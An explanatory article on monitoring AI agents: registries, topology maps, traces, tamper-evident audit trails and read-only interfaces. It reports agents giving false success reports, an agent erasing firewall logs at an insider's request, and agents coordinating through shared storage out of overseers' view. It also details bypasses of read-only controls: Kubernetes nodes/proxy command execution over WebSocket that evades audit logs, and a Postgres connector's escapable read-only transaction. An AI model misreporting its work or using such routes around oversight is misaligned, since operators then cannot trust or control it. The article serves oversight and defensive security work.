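# Read-only monitoring and audit trails for AI agents

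## Agents, maps of agents and audit trails

Organisations use read-only monitoring and audit trails to keep track of the AI agents they run. In read-only monitoring, administrators use an interface that shows every agent, what it can do and what it communicates with, but cannot change any of this. An audit trail is a durable, protected record of the agents' actions. Investigators use it to determine whether an action followed the rules and, if not, who is responsible.

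For decades, administrators have mapped their networks and accountants have kept audit trails of transactions. Agents are harder to map and audit because they choose their next step while running and hand work to one another, so nobody can determine the map or the trail from the program code in advance.

### Agents, tools and delegation

An agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from its user. A tool is a function or service that an agent can call. *Understanding Agent Mesh*, documentation from the messaging software vendor Solace, gives searching a database and generating a chart as examples. Unlike a chatbot's text, which goes to a person who decides what to do with it, an agent's output may be a tool call that other software executes at once. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian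 Signals Directorate wrote with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, makes a similar distinction. It adds that some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task.

In the invented example used throughout, a company has three agents handle its refunds. The intake agent reads customers' messages and works out what they want. It asks the records agent, which can query the customer database, whether the order exists and what the customer paid. If a refund is due, the intake agent passes the case to the payments agent, which can send money through a payment service. The database and the payment service are the tools. Company rules let the agents pay refunds of up to 200 euros by themselves, but a person must approve larger ones.

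When the intake agent passes the case on, it delegates. The delegation chain is the sequence from the person who gave a task, through each agent, to the tool that acted. Here it runs from the customer through the intake agent and the payments agent to the payment service. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler example in which agent A asks agent B to delete a file, B deletes it, and it is unclear who is accountable. At the refund desk, the customer who starts the chain can ask for money but cannot authorise the payment. That authority comes from the company's rules and, above 200 euros, from the employee who approves. An entry reading "payments agent paid 340 euros" omits the rest of the chain and the source of the authority to pay.

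A company with hundreds of agents can't keep track of them from memory, so it needs an agent registry, a list of its known agents with their owners, capabilities and permissions. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry overview* describes one such product, a central catalogue of agents, tools and Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A registry can become outdated, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors advise developers to compare it periodically with the agents actually running.

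Connections have the same problem. A declared channel is a connection listed in the registry or configuration. An observed channel is one that appears in recorded traffic, whether or not anyone declared it. The topology is the map of agents, tools and the channels between them.

### Why software that acts needs different records

A chatbot's transcript is close to a full account of what the software did, but the refund desk's transcript may end with "your refund is on its way" even though the payment service rejected the transfer or made it twice. Language models produce plausible text when they lack the facts, including when they report on their own work. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

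An investigator also cannot settle the matter by running the agent again. The same prompt may lead to different actions, because the model's output is partly random and its context and surroundings have changed since the first run. Rerunning the refund could also pay the customer twice.

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. They argue that in most deployed systems nobody could establish with confidence what happened or who was responsible, because retries, approvals and handoffs between agents are often missing from the records. This is a strong claim to make about most systems, since their evidence comes from open-source projects. They acknowledge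 that they did not examine commercial deployments, some of which may keep better records internally.

The cyber agencies describe a similar hypothetical case involving payments. Several agents plan, retrieve and execute, each within a narrow scope. When a wrong payment results, fragmented logs obscure which component or design choice caused it. CISA (2026), the US agency among the co-authors, named "accountability gaps" as a risk when it announced the guidance in May.

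### Topology view, trace and audit trail

Three kinds of record are in common use, and vendors do not always keep their names apart.

| | Topology view | Trace | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What exists and what connects to what, now? | How did this run proceed, and where did it fail or slow down? | Who did what, on whose authority and within which rules? |
| Usual reader | Administrators and security staff | Developers and operators | Investigators, auditors, regulators |
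| Time span | The present or the very recent past | One run, for as long as debugging requires | From the action until nobody can call it into question |
| Trust required | Current and complete enough to manage by | Accurate enough to debug with | Strong enough to convince someone who distrusts the operator |

Google Cloud's topology view shows how short an agent map's time span can be. According to *View agent relationships*, the platform uses aggregated trace data to map communication for registered agents and others it has discovered. The connections show latency and error rates for only the most recent hour, and *Agent topology graphs* states that users cannot change this range. An hour is enough for an administrator checking whether a payments agent is failing now, but it doesn't help someone investigating what happened last Tuesday.

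A trace is a linked record of the steps in one run, which developers keep mainly for debugging and performance. It can contain nearly everything an auditor would want and still not be an audit trail, because the difference is largely in how people store and protect the record. Solace's *Monitoring Your Agent Mesh* describes a product with a live view of registered agents, a viewer that draws the path of a single request, and log files that list every component on that path with precise times. Solace calls these files "a comprehensive audit trail", but they are traces in the terms used here, because the software by default writes them to a folder under /tmp, a directory that many systems empty at restart, and the documentation mentions no protection against editing.

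Official definitions of an audit trail require more. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine a transaction "from inception to results". The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for card payments, says the trail must be "independently verifiable", so that a reader need not rely on the operator's word. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act also requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, so that regulators can check whether a system operated as intended.

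There are particular reasons to apply the stricter standard to agents. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious insider asks an agent with broad write access to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. A record that an agent can erase is poor evidence about that agent, so an audit trail should at least be tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect a later alteration even if nothing prevented it.

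Tamper-evident logs can still mislead readers about who was behind an action. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity. The resulting logs look legitimate, and every entry could pass a check for tampering.

### One refund, two records

Suppose the payments agent refunded a customer 340 euros on a Tuesday, and the following Monday a bookkeeper asks who approved it. In the audit trail she finds an entry for the payment with the amount and the intake agent's request that led to it. The entry should also include the name of the employee who approved it. She couldn't find that name in the topology view, which shows three agents, two tools and the channels between them, including the one from the payments agent to the payment service. This map looked the same before and after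 the payment, and an archive of old maps wouldn't help her either, because approved and unapproved refunds use the same channel.

She then wants to know whether any other agent could make such a payment, but the trail is the wrong place to look. Suppose an engineer gave the records agent access to the payment service for a test last month and forgot to revoke it. The records agent hasn't paid anyone yet, so the trail contains no payment by it. A topology view shows the connection if it is built from permissions as well as traffic.

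In principle, the bookkeeper could work out the present state from the trail by replaying every permission change since the desk opened. But one unrecorded change would make the result wrong, and an agent set up outside the official process may never have appeared in the trail. The company therefore needs both the map and the trail, and each agent must have the same identity in both so that the bookkeeper can trace it from one to the other.

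### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people often use loosely. Accountability, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for a violation. A system is auditable when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

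The bookkeeper's enquiry at the refund desk is auditing. Whether she can finish it depends on the desk's auditability, which the company determined when it decided what to record. Her enquiry concerns a policy-relevant action, meaning one to which a rule of the organisation or the law applies. The rule about 200 euros is simple enough for a machine to check. According to Nian and colleagues, the result of such a check can be compliance, violation or undecidable. If the log has no field for approvals, every refund above 200 euros is undecidable, and storing more events or adding more auditors would not change that.

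This is also why the paper considers ordinary monitoring dashboards insufficient. A dashboard may display every prompt and tool name but omit approvals, the caller's identity and any guarantee that the entries are intact. The paper divides auditability into five conditions, from recoverable actions to the integrity of the evidence.

The paper's central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". This is close to true by definition, given how the paper defines the terms. In the everyday sense, a company can be accountable without any records, since a court may hold it liable for a wrongful payment without learning which agent made it. But without records, the company loses the ability to find out which rule, component or employee failed, and to defend itself if none did.

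Even perfect records do not make anyone accountable for the payments agent. The Australian Signals Directorate treats assigning accountability as a separate task and recommends that an organisation's policies define legal accountability and risk ownership for its agents. Nian and colleagues have not yet used their scheme to audit a deployed system completely. Their distinction helps locate a failure, but nobody has shown that a system that satisfies it produces defensible verdicts in practice.

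### Where the two aims pull against each other

A monitoring interface is the console, endpoint or programming interface through which people or software view agents. It is read-only if it cannot cause a state change, which is any lasting effect on agents, their data, permissions or settings, or on outside systems. This depends on what the interface could do, not on how its permission is labelled. Interfaces can easily fail this test. Solace lists among its monitoring tools a web console with a tab for sending and receiving messages by hand to check how the system behaves. A test message is harmless in many systems, but at the refund desk a message to the payments agent may be a request for money. There is also pressure to add controls to monitoring interfaces, since the person who notices an agent misbehaving would like a stop button on the same screen.

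Another conflict arises over where to record agents' calls. The payments agent's own log is reliable only if the agent under investigation is honest and works correctly, and the payment service's log starts at the transfer, so it omits what led to it. A gateway, a component that agents' calls must pass through, can record each call in full before it takes effect, including calls it refuses, but it can also hold or block calls. Nian and colleagues argue that only a mechanism operating during execution can both observe live actions and create protected evidence of them as they occur. An organisation that insists on a recorder with no power over its agents will therefore probably lose some evidence. If it uses a gateway instead, anyone who can change the gateway's settings may be able to change what the desk pays as well as what the trail contains.

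Viewing the logs must itself be logged, because the refund desk's logs contain customers' names, complaints and perhaps bank details, and the company has to know which of its staff read them. NIST's definition of an *audit log* includes "records of system accesses". An interface that logs its visitors can still be read-only under the definition above, which covers only effects on the system observed. An entry in a separate access log doesn't change the agents, their permissions or the payment service. The strictest reading of "read-only" would rule out any lasting effect, including an access record, so no interface that logs its visitors could qualify. The access log has to be technically separate from the system observed. If it shares a disk with the payments agent, enough viewing could fill the disk and stop refunds.

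## Drawing the map of agents, capabilities and channels

A monitoring interface can display only the agents and channels on its underlying map. To draw this map, administrators list the agents with each one's owner, capabilities and permissions, and list the declared channels. They then derive the observed channels from traffic, compare them with the declared ones, and mark how old and how complete each item is. The information comes from registration, traces, and status reports that agents send while running.

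### Listing the agents

Most inventories begin with registration. A developer enters a new agent in the registry, or the platform that hosts the agent does so automatically. Microsoft includes a registry in Agent 365, its product for managing agents. According to Microsoft's *Discover and inventory existing agents in Agent 365 Registry*, Microsoft's own agents and those from Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool, enter the registry automatically. A preview feature imports agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie.

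A registry misses any agent that nobody has registered, even within one vendor's products. Microsoft describes the Agent 365 registry as a unified inventory of all agents in an organisation, but adds that some older "agent identity blueprints" may not appear until someone registers them. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, lists only agents that have an Entra identity, so an administrator may find fewer agents there than in Agent 365.

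Agent 365's map also shows a count of "unmanaged" agents, which Microsoft defines as agents created or managed outside Agent 365, without its risk protection and observability. This count can include only agents the system has some record of. If a bookkeeper writes a small agent to chase late refunds and runs it on her own laptop, it would probably appear in neither the managed nor the unmanaged group.

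Such agents are hard to find by other means too. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. An inventory of installed software misses a script of a few dozen lines because it has no installer. Network monitoring may show an encrypted connection to a model provider, but not which program opened it, and it shows nothing if the model runs on the laptop. Behaviour is also a poor guide, because many installers and administrators' scripts keep a connection open and run commands, as agents do.

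Canale and Soulis built a detector that combines a program's behaviour with the identity of the service it contacts. They tested it on 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 harmless workloads, with five repetitions on a single workstation. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every "behavioural twin", a program identical to an agent except that it talks to a non-AI service. The detector flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs, but only about one scan in three detected an agent that ran intermittently. The detector runs hourly. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding that agent, the probability that eight scans would all miss it would be (2/3)⁸, or about 4 per cent. Independence is a generous assumption, because scans on the hour could indefinitely miss a script that always runs for two minutes at half past.

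Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many agents companies miss. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January. In the past year, 82 per cent had discovered previously unknown agents, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. The Alliance contrasts this with the 68 per cent who reported high confidence in their visibility, but the two answers are compatible because an organisation that searches thoroughly will find agents that others overlook. The 82 per cent is also a share of respondents, so a bank that found one stray agent among 500 counts the same as one that found 400. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

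Canale and Soulis cite another vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8 per cent of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of those servers were outside the central inventory. The same vendor reports that about a third of an organisation's AI is visible to its security programme. Administrators want to know what share of their company's agents is missing from its registry. The visibility figure is closer to that, but it is the vendor's own and covers AI in general. None of these numbers is an independent measurement of the missing share.

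### Owners, capabilities and permissions

For each agent on the list, administrators record who is responsible for it, what it can do and what it may access. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) lists the fields of a registry record, including the agent's publisher, platform, owner, permissions, and access to data and tools. According to a footnote, some agents have only a subset of these fields, depending on the source platform and on how developers built and registered the agent. For example, Microsoft provides details of capabilities, data sources and custom actions only for custom agents.

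An empty field can mean that an agent has no access of that kind or that nobody supplied the information. The map needs separate labels for these cases, such as "none" and "unknown". If the records agent's entry leaves payment permissions blank, an administrator who reads that as "none" will conclude that the agent cannot make payments, even if it can.

Capabilities and permissions also need separate fields. The records agent's listed capability is to look up orders, and that was still accurate while it had test access to the payment service. Only a list of its permissions would have shown that it could send money.

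Microsoft divides permissions into two types. With application permissions, an agent acts without a signed-in user and can often reach data across the whole organisation. With delegated permissions, it acts for a signed-in user and within that user's rights, so its reach depends on who is using it and the map cannot give one fixed list. The same name, such as User.Read.All, can refer to either type, so an administrator needs to know the type as well as the name to work out what an agent could do with nobody signed in.

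The owner field becomes outdated when people leave. Microsoft's Agent 365 map counts the agents whose owners have left the organisation, and administrators can assign new owners. There may be nobody else who knows why such an agent exists or whether a strange connection is intentional, which makes the later steps harder.

### Declared channels

Administrators can find declared channels in the registry and in agents' configuration files. Canale and Soulis point out that agent programs commonly list their MCP servers in files in the user's profile, so an administrator can read the connections even when the agent is not running. Many programs also read configuration files in individual project folders, which the detector in their study did not check. An administrator who relied on profiles alone would miss the servers listed there.

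The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. As Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, note, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible links between pairs, which makes 15 links for 6 agents and 1,225 for 50. The refund desk has only three pairs, and its administrators can list the channels by hand. They give each channel the direction of the agent that starts the exchange, so a reply does not count as a separate channel. After revoking the records agent's test access, they have five declared channels:

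- intake agent to records agent
- intake agent to payments agent
- payments agent to intake agent
- records agent to customer database
- payments agent to payment service

### Observed channels

Solace's Agent Mesh shows both kinds of channel in different places. Its live view of registered agents includes their capabilities and their place in a hierarchy. Agents periodically send registration messages to announce that they are available, so nobody has to update the list by hand. An agent's announcement doesn't show which agents it has exchanged messages with, but administrators can see this by subscribing to the messages on the event broker, the software that passes messages between agents. Solace says this shows actual communication patterns "regardless of how they're configured".

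The subscription covers messages that agents send each other through the broker. If the refund desk's agents call the database, the payment service and any other storage directly, those calls won't appear, and the administrators will see only the messages from the intake agent to the other two agents.

Google Cloud builds topology graphs from traces, and these graphs can include calls that don't pass through a broker. Developers first have to instrument their applications with OpenTelemetry, a common standard for recording traces. According to Google Cloud, the graph only uses traces from projects that are within a chosen scope and belong to the same organisation.

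Google Cloud also limits which components can appear:

- Agents must run on one of a few Google products. Those on its Kubernetes service must also be in the registry.
- MCP servers from outside Google's own range must be in the registry.
- The results leave out other components, such as tools and models, as well as Workspace Agents.

The refund desk's database and payment service would therefore be missing unless the agents reached them through MCP servers. Registering a server can create another gap, because the graph shows no connections to a server that Google's software classes as a shared resource. A file store behind such a server would appear as an isolated point, however many agents used it. The latency and error rates also cover only a one-hour window.

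Microsoft's map of a single agent covers the last 7 or 30 days, which is better for finding rare connections. It relies on telemetry from agents that developers have integrated with Agent 365, and shows only the agent's top 50 users and top 50 tools. This limit is fine for studying adoption but could be a problem for security, because a tool that an agent calls once a month may be the one that transfers money.

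Traces from several frameworks are harder to combine because the frameworks log in different formats. Frameworks also may not record which agent communicated with which, so analysts have to infer this from the interactions. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes recovering this communication topology from traces as underexplored. Gosmar and colleagues give three reasons why a span, the record of one operation, may be missing from a trace: nothing happened, the software kept only a sample of spans and dropped this one, or the agent died. Traces can therefore give good evidence that a channel exists, but only weak evidence that one doesn't.

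### Comparing the two lists

Suppose the refund desk's administrators collect a week of traffic from the broker, the tools and the company's storage. They observe six channels.

| Channel | Declared | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent to records agent | Yes | Yes |
| Intake agent to payments agent | Yes | Yes |
| Payments agent to intake agent | Yes | No |
| Records agent to customer database | Yes | Yes |
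| Payments agent to payment service | Yes | Yes |
| Records agent to shared file store | No | Yes |
| Payments agent to shared file store | No | Yes |

The traffic confirms four of the five declared channels (80 per cent), and the fifth may be obsolete. Two of the six observed channels (33 per cent) are undeclared. The unconfirmed channel and the undeclared ones call for different work from the administrators. The two percentages have different denominators, and neither covers channels that are missing from both lists.

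The administrators should not delete the unused channel yet. If the payments agent contacts the intake agent only when a transfer fails, a week without failures would also leave the channel unused. Without the channel, the next customer whose transfer failed might hear nothing. To check, the administrators can look at a longer period or make a transfer fail in a test system.

The two undeclared channels are more worrying. In the registry, the records agent and the payments agent have no connection. But if the records agent can write a file and the payments agent can read it, information can pass between them without going through the intake agent. A file containing "order 5512: refund approved" might be enough to start a payment.

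### Channels through shared storage

Developers often build such channels on purpose. *Context Engineering 2.0* (2025) describes shared memory as a common way for agents to communicate indirectly, in which one agent leaves information and another checks for it later. A store designed for this is easier to map as a channel than storage that was never meant for communication.

Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, tested this case directly. In each run, they gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a memory store. The instructions described the store as an aid to the agent's own work and did not mention other agents. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one calculation, so neither could find the answer alone. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system.

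With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents reached the correct joint answer in 49 of 50 runs in the original system and 47 of 50 in the rebuilt one. When each agent had a private store with an identical interface, the figure fell to 0 of 50 in both systems. This is strong evidence that the shared store was the channel, since the experimenters removed only the sharing.

Other models rarely or never read another agent's entry in the original system's main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 2 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. Yet when the experimenters put the missing half in the store beforehand, both models used it in nearly every run. Their main failure was in writing down their own results. At the refund desk, an agent that never leaves notes for others may still act on a note it finds.

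Removing the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions also cut the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent read another agent's entry from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both systems. So a developer who adds an ordinary reminder to an agent's instructions could open a channel without changing any permission or connection. Administrators would have to recheck the traffic after such an edit, even though the registry had not changed.

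The study used small artificial tasks whose wording gave both agents obvious names for their results, which made the entries easy to find. It doesn't show how often agents in companies communicate this way, and it doesn't establish intent, because some reads were accidents. In one run, two agents with unrelated tasks saved results under the same name. One of them read the other's number, noticed that it was wrong for its own task and ignored it. As an example from outside the laboratory, the study cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared package cache as a message board.

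Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend that organisations treat shared state as a communication channel, give agents separate namespaces within it and log its use. For the map, the log has to record the agent, the item and the time of each read and write. The administrators can then apply the study's measure and look for cases where one agent read an item that another had last written. If the payments agent has only read files it wrote itself, the store is a possible channel between the two agents but not yet an observed one.

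Administrators can find the possible channels from permissions alone. For each store, they list the agents that can write to it and the agents that can read from it. Each pair of a writer and a different reader is a possible channel. At the refund desk, both agents can read and write, so the store adds two channels, one in each direction. If ten agents had full access to it, there would be 90. Separate namespaces would remove most of these and would probably take less work than checking all 90.

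### Marking age and completeness

The map now combines items of very different ages. The registry entry for the records agent may be six months old, while the last message on a channel passed a minute ago. If the interface draws both with the same solid line, administrators cannot tell old information from recent, so each item needs the date it was last confirmed. For example, the registry sync in Microsoft's Agent 365 shows the last run date, the status and any errors for each connection to an outside platform. The date matters because administrators start each sync by hand, and scheduled syncs are promised for a later release.

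For the current condition of agents, status reports are more useful than registration. The Agent Status Protocol, which Gosmar and colleagues published in October 2026, is a proposal for a common format. Agents send short messages to a status server, which passes the combined picture to dashboards. It has five dimensions, which can vary independently:

- *Lifecycle* covers whether the agent is running and has work, with states such as idle, busy and offline.
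- *Health* covers whether it is working properly. An agent may be healthy, for example, or blocked by a provider's rate limit.
- *Task* gives the state of each piece of work, such as working, awaiting approval or completed.
- *Floor* covers turn-taking in a conversation among several agents, including which one currently has the right to speak.
- *Governance* covers restrictions on the agent, such as quarantine after a suspected attack.

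At the refund desk, the payments agent could be busy, healthy and unrestricted while one of its tasks awaits approval for a 340-euro refund. Checking only that the agent's program is running would not reveal the pending approval.

Each agent declares how often it will send a heartbeat, a message showing that it is still running. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 times that interval, it marks the agent as unreachable. This takes 25 seconds with a ten-second interval, but the longest permitted interval is 300 seconds, so an agent could have stopped running twelve and a half minutes before the map changed. The server should keep displaying the agent's last known task and floor states but mark them as stale. The 340-euro refund would still appear as awaiting approval, with a warning that this may no longer be true. If the server deleted the entry instead, an administrator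 might not realise that a payment was in progress when the heartbeats stopped.

Heartbeats do not reveal when an agent is running but stuck, or when it reports falsely because an attacker controls it. For stuck agents, the protocol has an optional counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step. For false reports, the server shows other components' observations next to the agent's own report. If the payments agent reports that it is healthy while the intake agent's calls to it keep timing out, the administrator sees both.

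The administrators could not draw the map from the protocol alone and would need to combine it with the other sources. Its messages have no standard fields for an agent's owner, its permissions or the other agents it communicates with, and Gosmar and colleagues leave the discovery of agents out of scope. An agent lists its capabilities when it registers, but the specification has no message for updating them later. It is also an early draft that still needs independent testing.

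| Source | What it adds to the map | What it leaves out | Date to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Owners, capabilities, permissions, declared channels | Unregistered agents and undeclared channels | Last update or sync |
| Status reports | Current condition of each reporting agent | Agents that don't report, and most channels | Last message from the agent |
| Traces and message traffic | Observed channels | Unused channels and anything without recording | Last observed use, and the period covered |

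The map should also mark where it is incomplete. Gosmar and colleagues advise that software reporting on an agent's behalf should leave a state blank rather than guess it. The same rule would suit channels. Where an agent has no tracing, the map should show "not recorded", because a blank space would make the agent look as if it had no channels.

### What "complete visibility" can mean

Solace says that its broker subscription provides "complete visibility into your mesh's message flows". That may well be true of the messages agents send through the broker, but agents can also influence one another through other channels. At the refund desk, the subscription would cover only two of the six observed channels, and an administrator who took "complete" to mean all of them would wrongly conclude that the records agent and the payments agent had no contact.

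No product can remove this limit, because any place that one agent can write to and another can read from is a possible channel. Such places include file stores, package caches, shared mailboxes, calendars and the comment field of a customer record. Nobody can list them all without first deciding which systems to examine. A map can therefore be complete only within a stated boundary, which should specify the agents, systems and period covered.

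For the refund desk, the administrators could write that for one week the map covers the three registered agents, their traffic through the broker, their calls to the database and the payment service, and their use of the company file store. They can test this claim by sending a message over each type of channel and checking that it appears on the map. The bookkeeper's agent on her laptop and a mailbox that two agents can open are outside the boundary. If either worries the company, it has to widen the boundary and collect new records, because neither appears on the existing map.

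## Keeping a monitoring interface from changing the system

Many people in a company may need to monitor its agents, including some who should never be able to send money or change permissions. The company can give all of them access to the monitoring interface if it is read-only, meaning that nobody can change the system's state through it.

The requirement that a monitoring interface not change the system applies to its credentials as well as the buttons on its screen. A console logs in to other systems with its own credentials, and an attacker who takes over the console can use them to make requests its designers never planned. Suppose the refund desk's console has no button for paying customers, but its account on the message broker can send messages as well as receive them. Anyone who controls the console can then ask the payments agent for money.

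### A reading permission that could run commands

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines. It runs the programs in isolated containers, which it groups into units called pods. On each machine, or node, a process called the kubelet starts the containers and responds to requests about them. Other software can request a list of pods, performance figures or logs from the kubelet. It can also use the kubelet to run a command inside a container.

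A Kubernetes permission combines a resource with a verb. Normally "get" lets an account read, and the account needs "create" to run a command, so an administrator can usually tell from the verbs whether an account is read-only.

Monitoring tools used to read health data and pod lists from a kubelet port that required no login. Kubernetes now disables this port by default because leaving it open is bad security practice. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2862*, a proposal for narrower permissions, many monitoring tools then switched to the port that requires a login. A single resource, nodes/proxy, controlled access to almost everything on that port, including both checking a node's health and running code on it. Administrators gave their tools only "get" on nodes/proxy, which appeared to limit them to reading.

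In January 2026, a security researcher showed that an account with only the "get" permission could run commands. When a request to run a command arrives as an HTTP POST, the kubelet translates it into "create" and rejects it if the account has only "get". But software can also run commands over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that both sides can keep sending data, and the WebSocket standard requires every such connection to start with an HTTP GET. The kubelet checked permissions only for this opening request, which it translated into "get", and then ran the command.

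An attacker who controlled a monitoring tool's account and could reach a node's kubelet over the network could therefore run commands in any pod on that node, including privileged system pods. From there, the attacker might take over the whole cluster. If the refund desk ran on such a cluster, an intruder in its monitoring tool could have entered the payments agent's container and used the agent's access to the payment service.

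When someone runs a command through the API server, the cluster's main entry point, the audit log can record the full command. A direct connection to the kubelet bypasses that server. In the researcher's test of such a connection, the log didn't record the command. It showed only that the kubelet had checked whether the account had permission, which would have looked to an investigator like a routine check for a monitoring tool.

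The researcher also found 69 Helm charts (installation packages for Kubernetes) that mention the permission, including charts for products from Datadog, Elastic and Grafana. The number of charts doesn't show how many clusters were exposed. Some charts use the permission only if an administrator turns on an extra option, and many companies may block outside access to the kubelet's port.

Similar problems were already known. *When Is Read Only Not Read Only* (2024) warned about a Kubernetes role that has only read verbs and appears to give access only to information about pods. Red Hat recorded a request for a second check on pods/exec, a related permission, because customers expected running a command to require "create". Kubernetes added such a check in version 1.35.

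The maintainers refused to add a second check for nodes/proxy. They received the report in November 2025 and replied in January that the behaviour was "working as intended". They agreed that the permission was risky, but thought a second check would be brittle and might miss cases. They preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions to replace nodes/proxy. The researcher replied that the check for pods/exec proved a second check was feasible, and that adding narrower permissions would leave nodes/proxy as dangerous as before.

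The narrower permissions became generally available in version 1.36, which Kubernetes announced in April 2026. Administrators can now grant separate access to metrics, statistics, logs, pod lists, health checks and configuration. A tool that may read only metrics and statistics can't run commands, whatever kind of connection it uses. However, the kubelet still accepts the broader nodes/proxy permission so that existing tools keep working. The researcher's objection therefore still applies after an upgrade to any tool whose nodes/proxy permission administrators haven't replaced.

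The Kubernetes security documentation now states that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission", and recommends that administrators limit access to the kubelet's port. It also describes a similar problem with etcd, the database where a cluster stores its state. Some administrators issue etcd certificates meant only for health checks, but these typically also give full read and write access.

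### Checks in front of the database

Agents and monitoring consoles often read from databases through a connector, such as an MCP server, which passes on their queries and returns the results. Some connectors have a read-only mode that is supposed to prevent any query from changing data.

Anthropic published a connector of this kind for Postgres, a common database. It ran each query in a read-only transaction, a group of statements that the database treats as a unit and during which Postgres refuses to write anything. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that the connector accepted several statements in one query, including one that ended the transaction. Any later statements ran outside it, with all the rights of the connector's database account. Anyone writing a query could therefore get around the read-only rule, even though Postgres enforced it correctly.

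In Datadog's example, an attacker asks a company's chatbot to run a harmful query, and the agent passes the query to the connector, so the attacker doesn't need a login for the database.

The first release, in November 2024, contained the flaw, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog's staff found it independently and reported it with a fix in April 2025. Anthropic fixed the source code in May and archived the project the same day, but the packages people install still had the flaw. In August, the main package still had about 21,000 downloads a week. Automated systems can download a package many times, so the number of affected companies is unknown, but the abandoned connector was clearly still in use.

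Another design searches each query for forbidden words or patterns. Its developers have to anticipate every way to change data in SQL, the language of database queries, and a single omission can defeat the check. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787*, a security bulletin from 4 September 2026, describes one such incomplete list in an Amazon connector for Postgres. An attacker without a login might have changed data by placing SQL in content that a logged-in user then submitted. AWS fixed the list in version 1.1.7.

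Besides upgrading, AWS advises customers to connect through a database role with as few privileges as possible, so that "the database itself enforces the boundary regardless of what SQL reaches it". A read-only role should be able to connect, use the relevant schemas and select data from them. It should never be a superuser, because superusers can bypass row-level restrictions, read stored credentials and end other users' sessions. AWS recommends the list of forbidden inputs only as an additional layer of protection.

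A restricted role is safer than either kind of read-only mode because Postgres checks privileges when it executes a statement. By then, it has already determined what the statement does, so unusual wording doesn't affect the check.

Even so, Datadog found that a restricted role would not have completely fixed Anthropic's connector. The connector reused a pool of open database connections for different callers, so one caller could change a setting on a connection that made the next caller's queries fail if they took longer than a millisecond. If the refund desk's console shared a pool with the records agent, someone at the console could stop the agent from looking up orders, and refunds would stop too. The repaired connector accepts one statement at a time and closes the connection after each call.

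Stored functions can also let a read-only role change data. In Postgres, a query that only selects data can call a function, and some functions run with the rights of their owner instead of the caller. By default, every role may call a newly created function. If a developer at the refund desk has written a function that marks an order as refunded and runs with the developer's rights, a role that can only select data could change orders by calling it. AWS also recommends forcing read-only transactions for the role, but a session can override the usual Postgres setting for this. The administrators therefore have to revoke the right to call such functions.

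### One closed route among several

A restriction on one tool may have no effect if another tool can do the same thing. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this happens in coding agents, which write and run software. It tested OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode in a total of 13 configurations. Several of these have names, such as "Plan", that suggest the agent is restricted.

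The researchers first listed 599 outcomes that require some authority, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a credentials file. For each outcome, they specified the starting conditions and how to tell whether it had happened. For example, replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does. The agent may use any tool the configuration allows.

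They define a configuration's *system authority* as the share of these outcomes that it can bring about:

system authority = outcomes the configuration can bring about / all outcomes on the list

An outcome counts, however unlikely, if the agent can reach it in at least one permitted situation, alone or with a user or reviewer. Requiring approval doesn't lower the count if the action can go ahead once someone approves. Codex reached 597 outcomes in its two modes with approval and 599 with full access. Approval can prevent an agent from acting alone, but it doesn't make a system read-only.

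| Configuration | Outcomes reached, out of 599 | System authority |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan mode | 537 | 0.896 |
| Gemini CLI, Default mode | 552 | 0.922 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan mode | 76 | 0.127 |

OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using its ordinary file editor. But the agent can still use a shell to run almost any program on the computer, and it can delegate to other agents that also have a shell. It could therefore reach the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, none of which required the user's approval. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which eliminates most of the outcomes.

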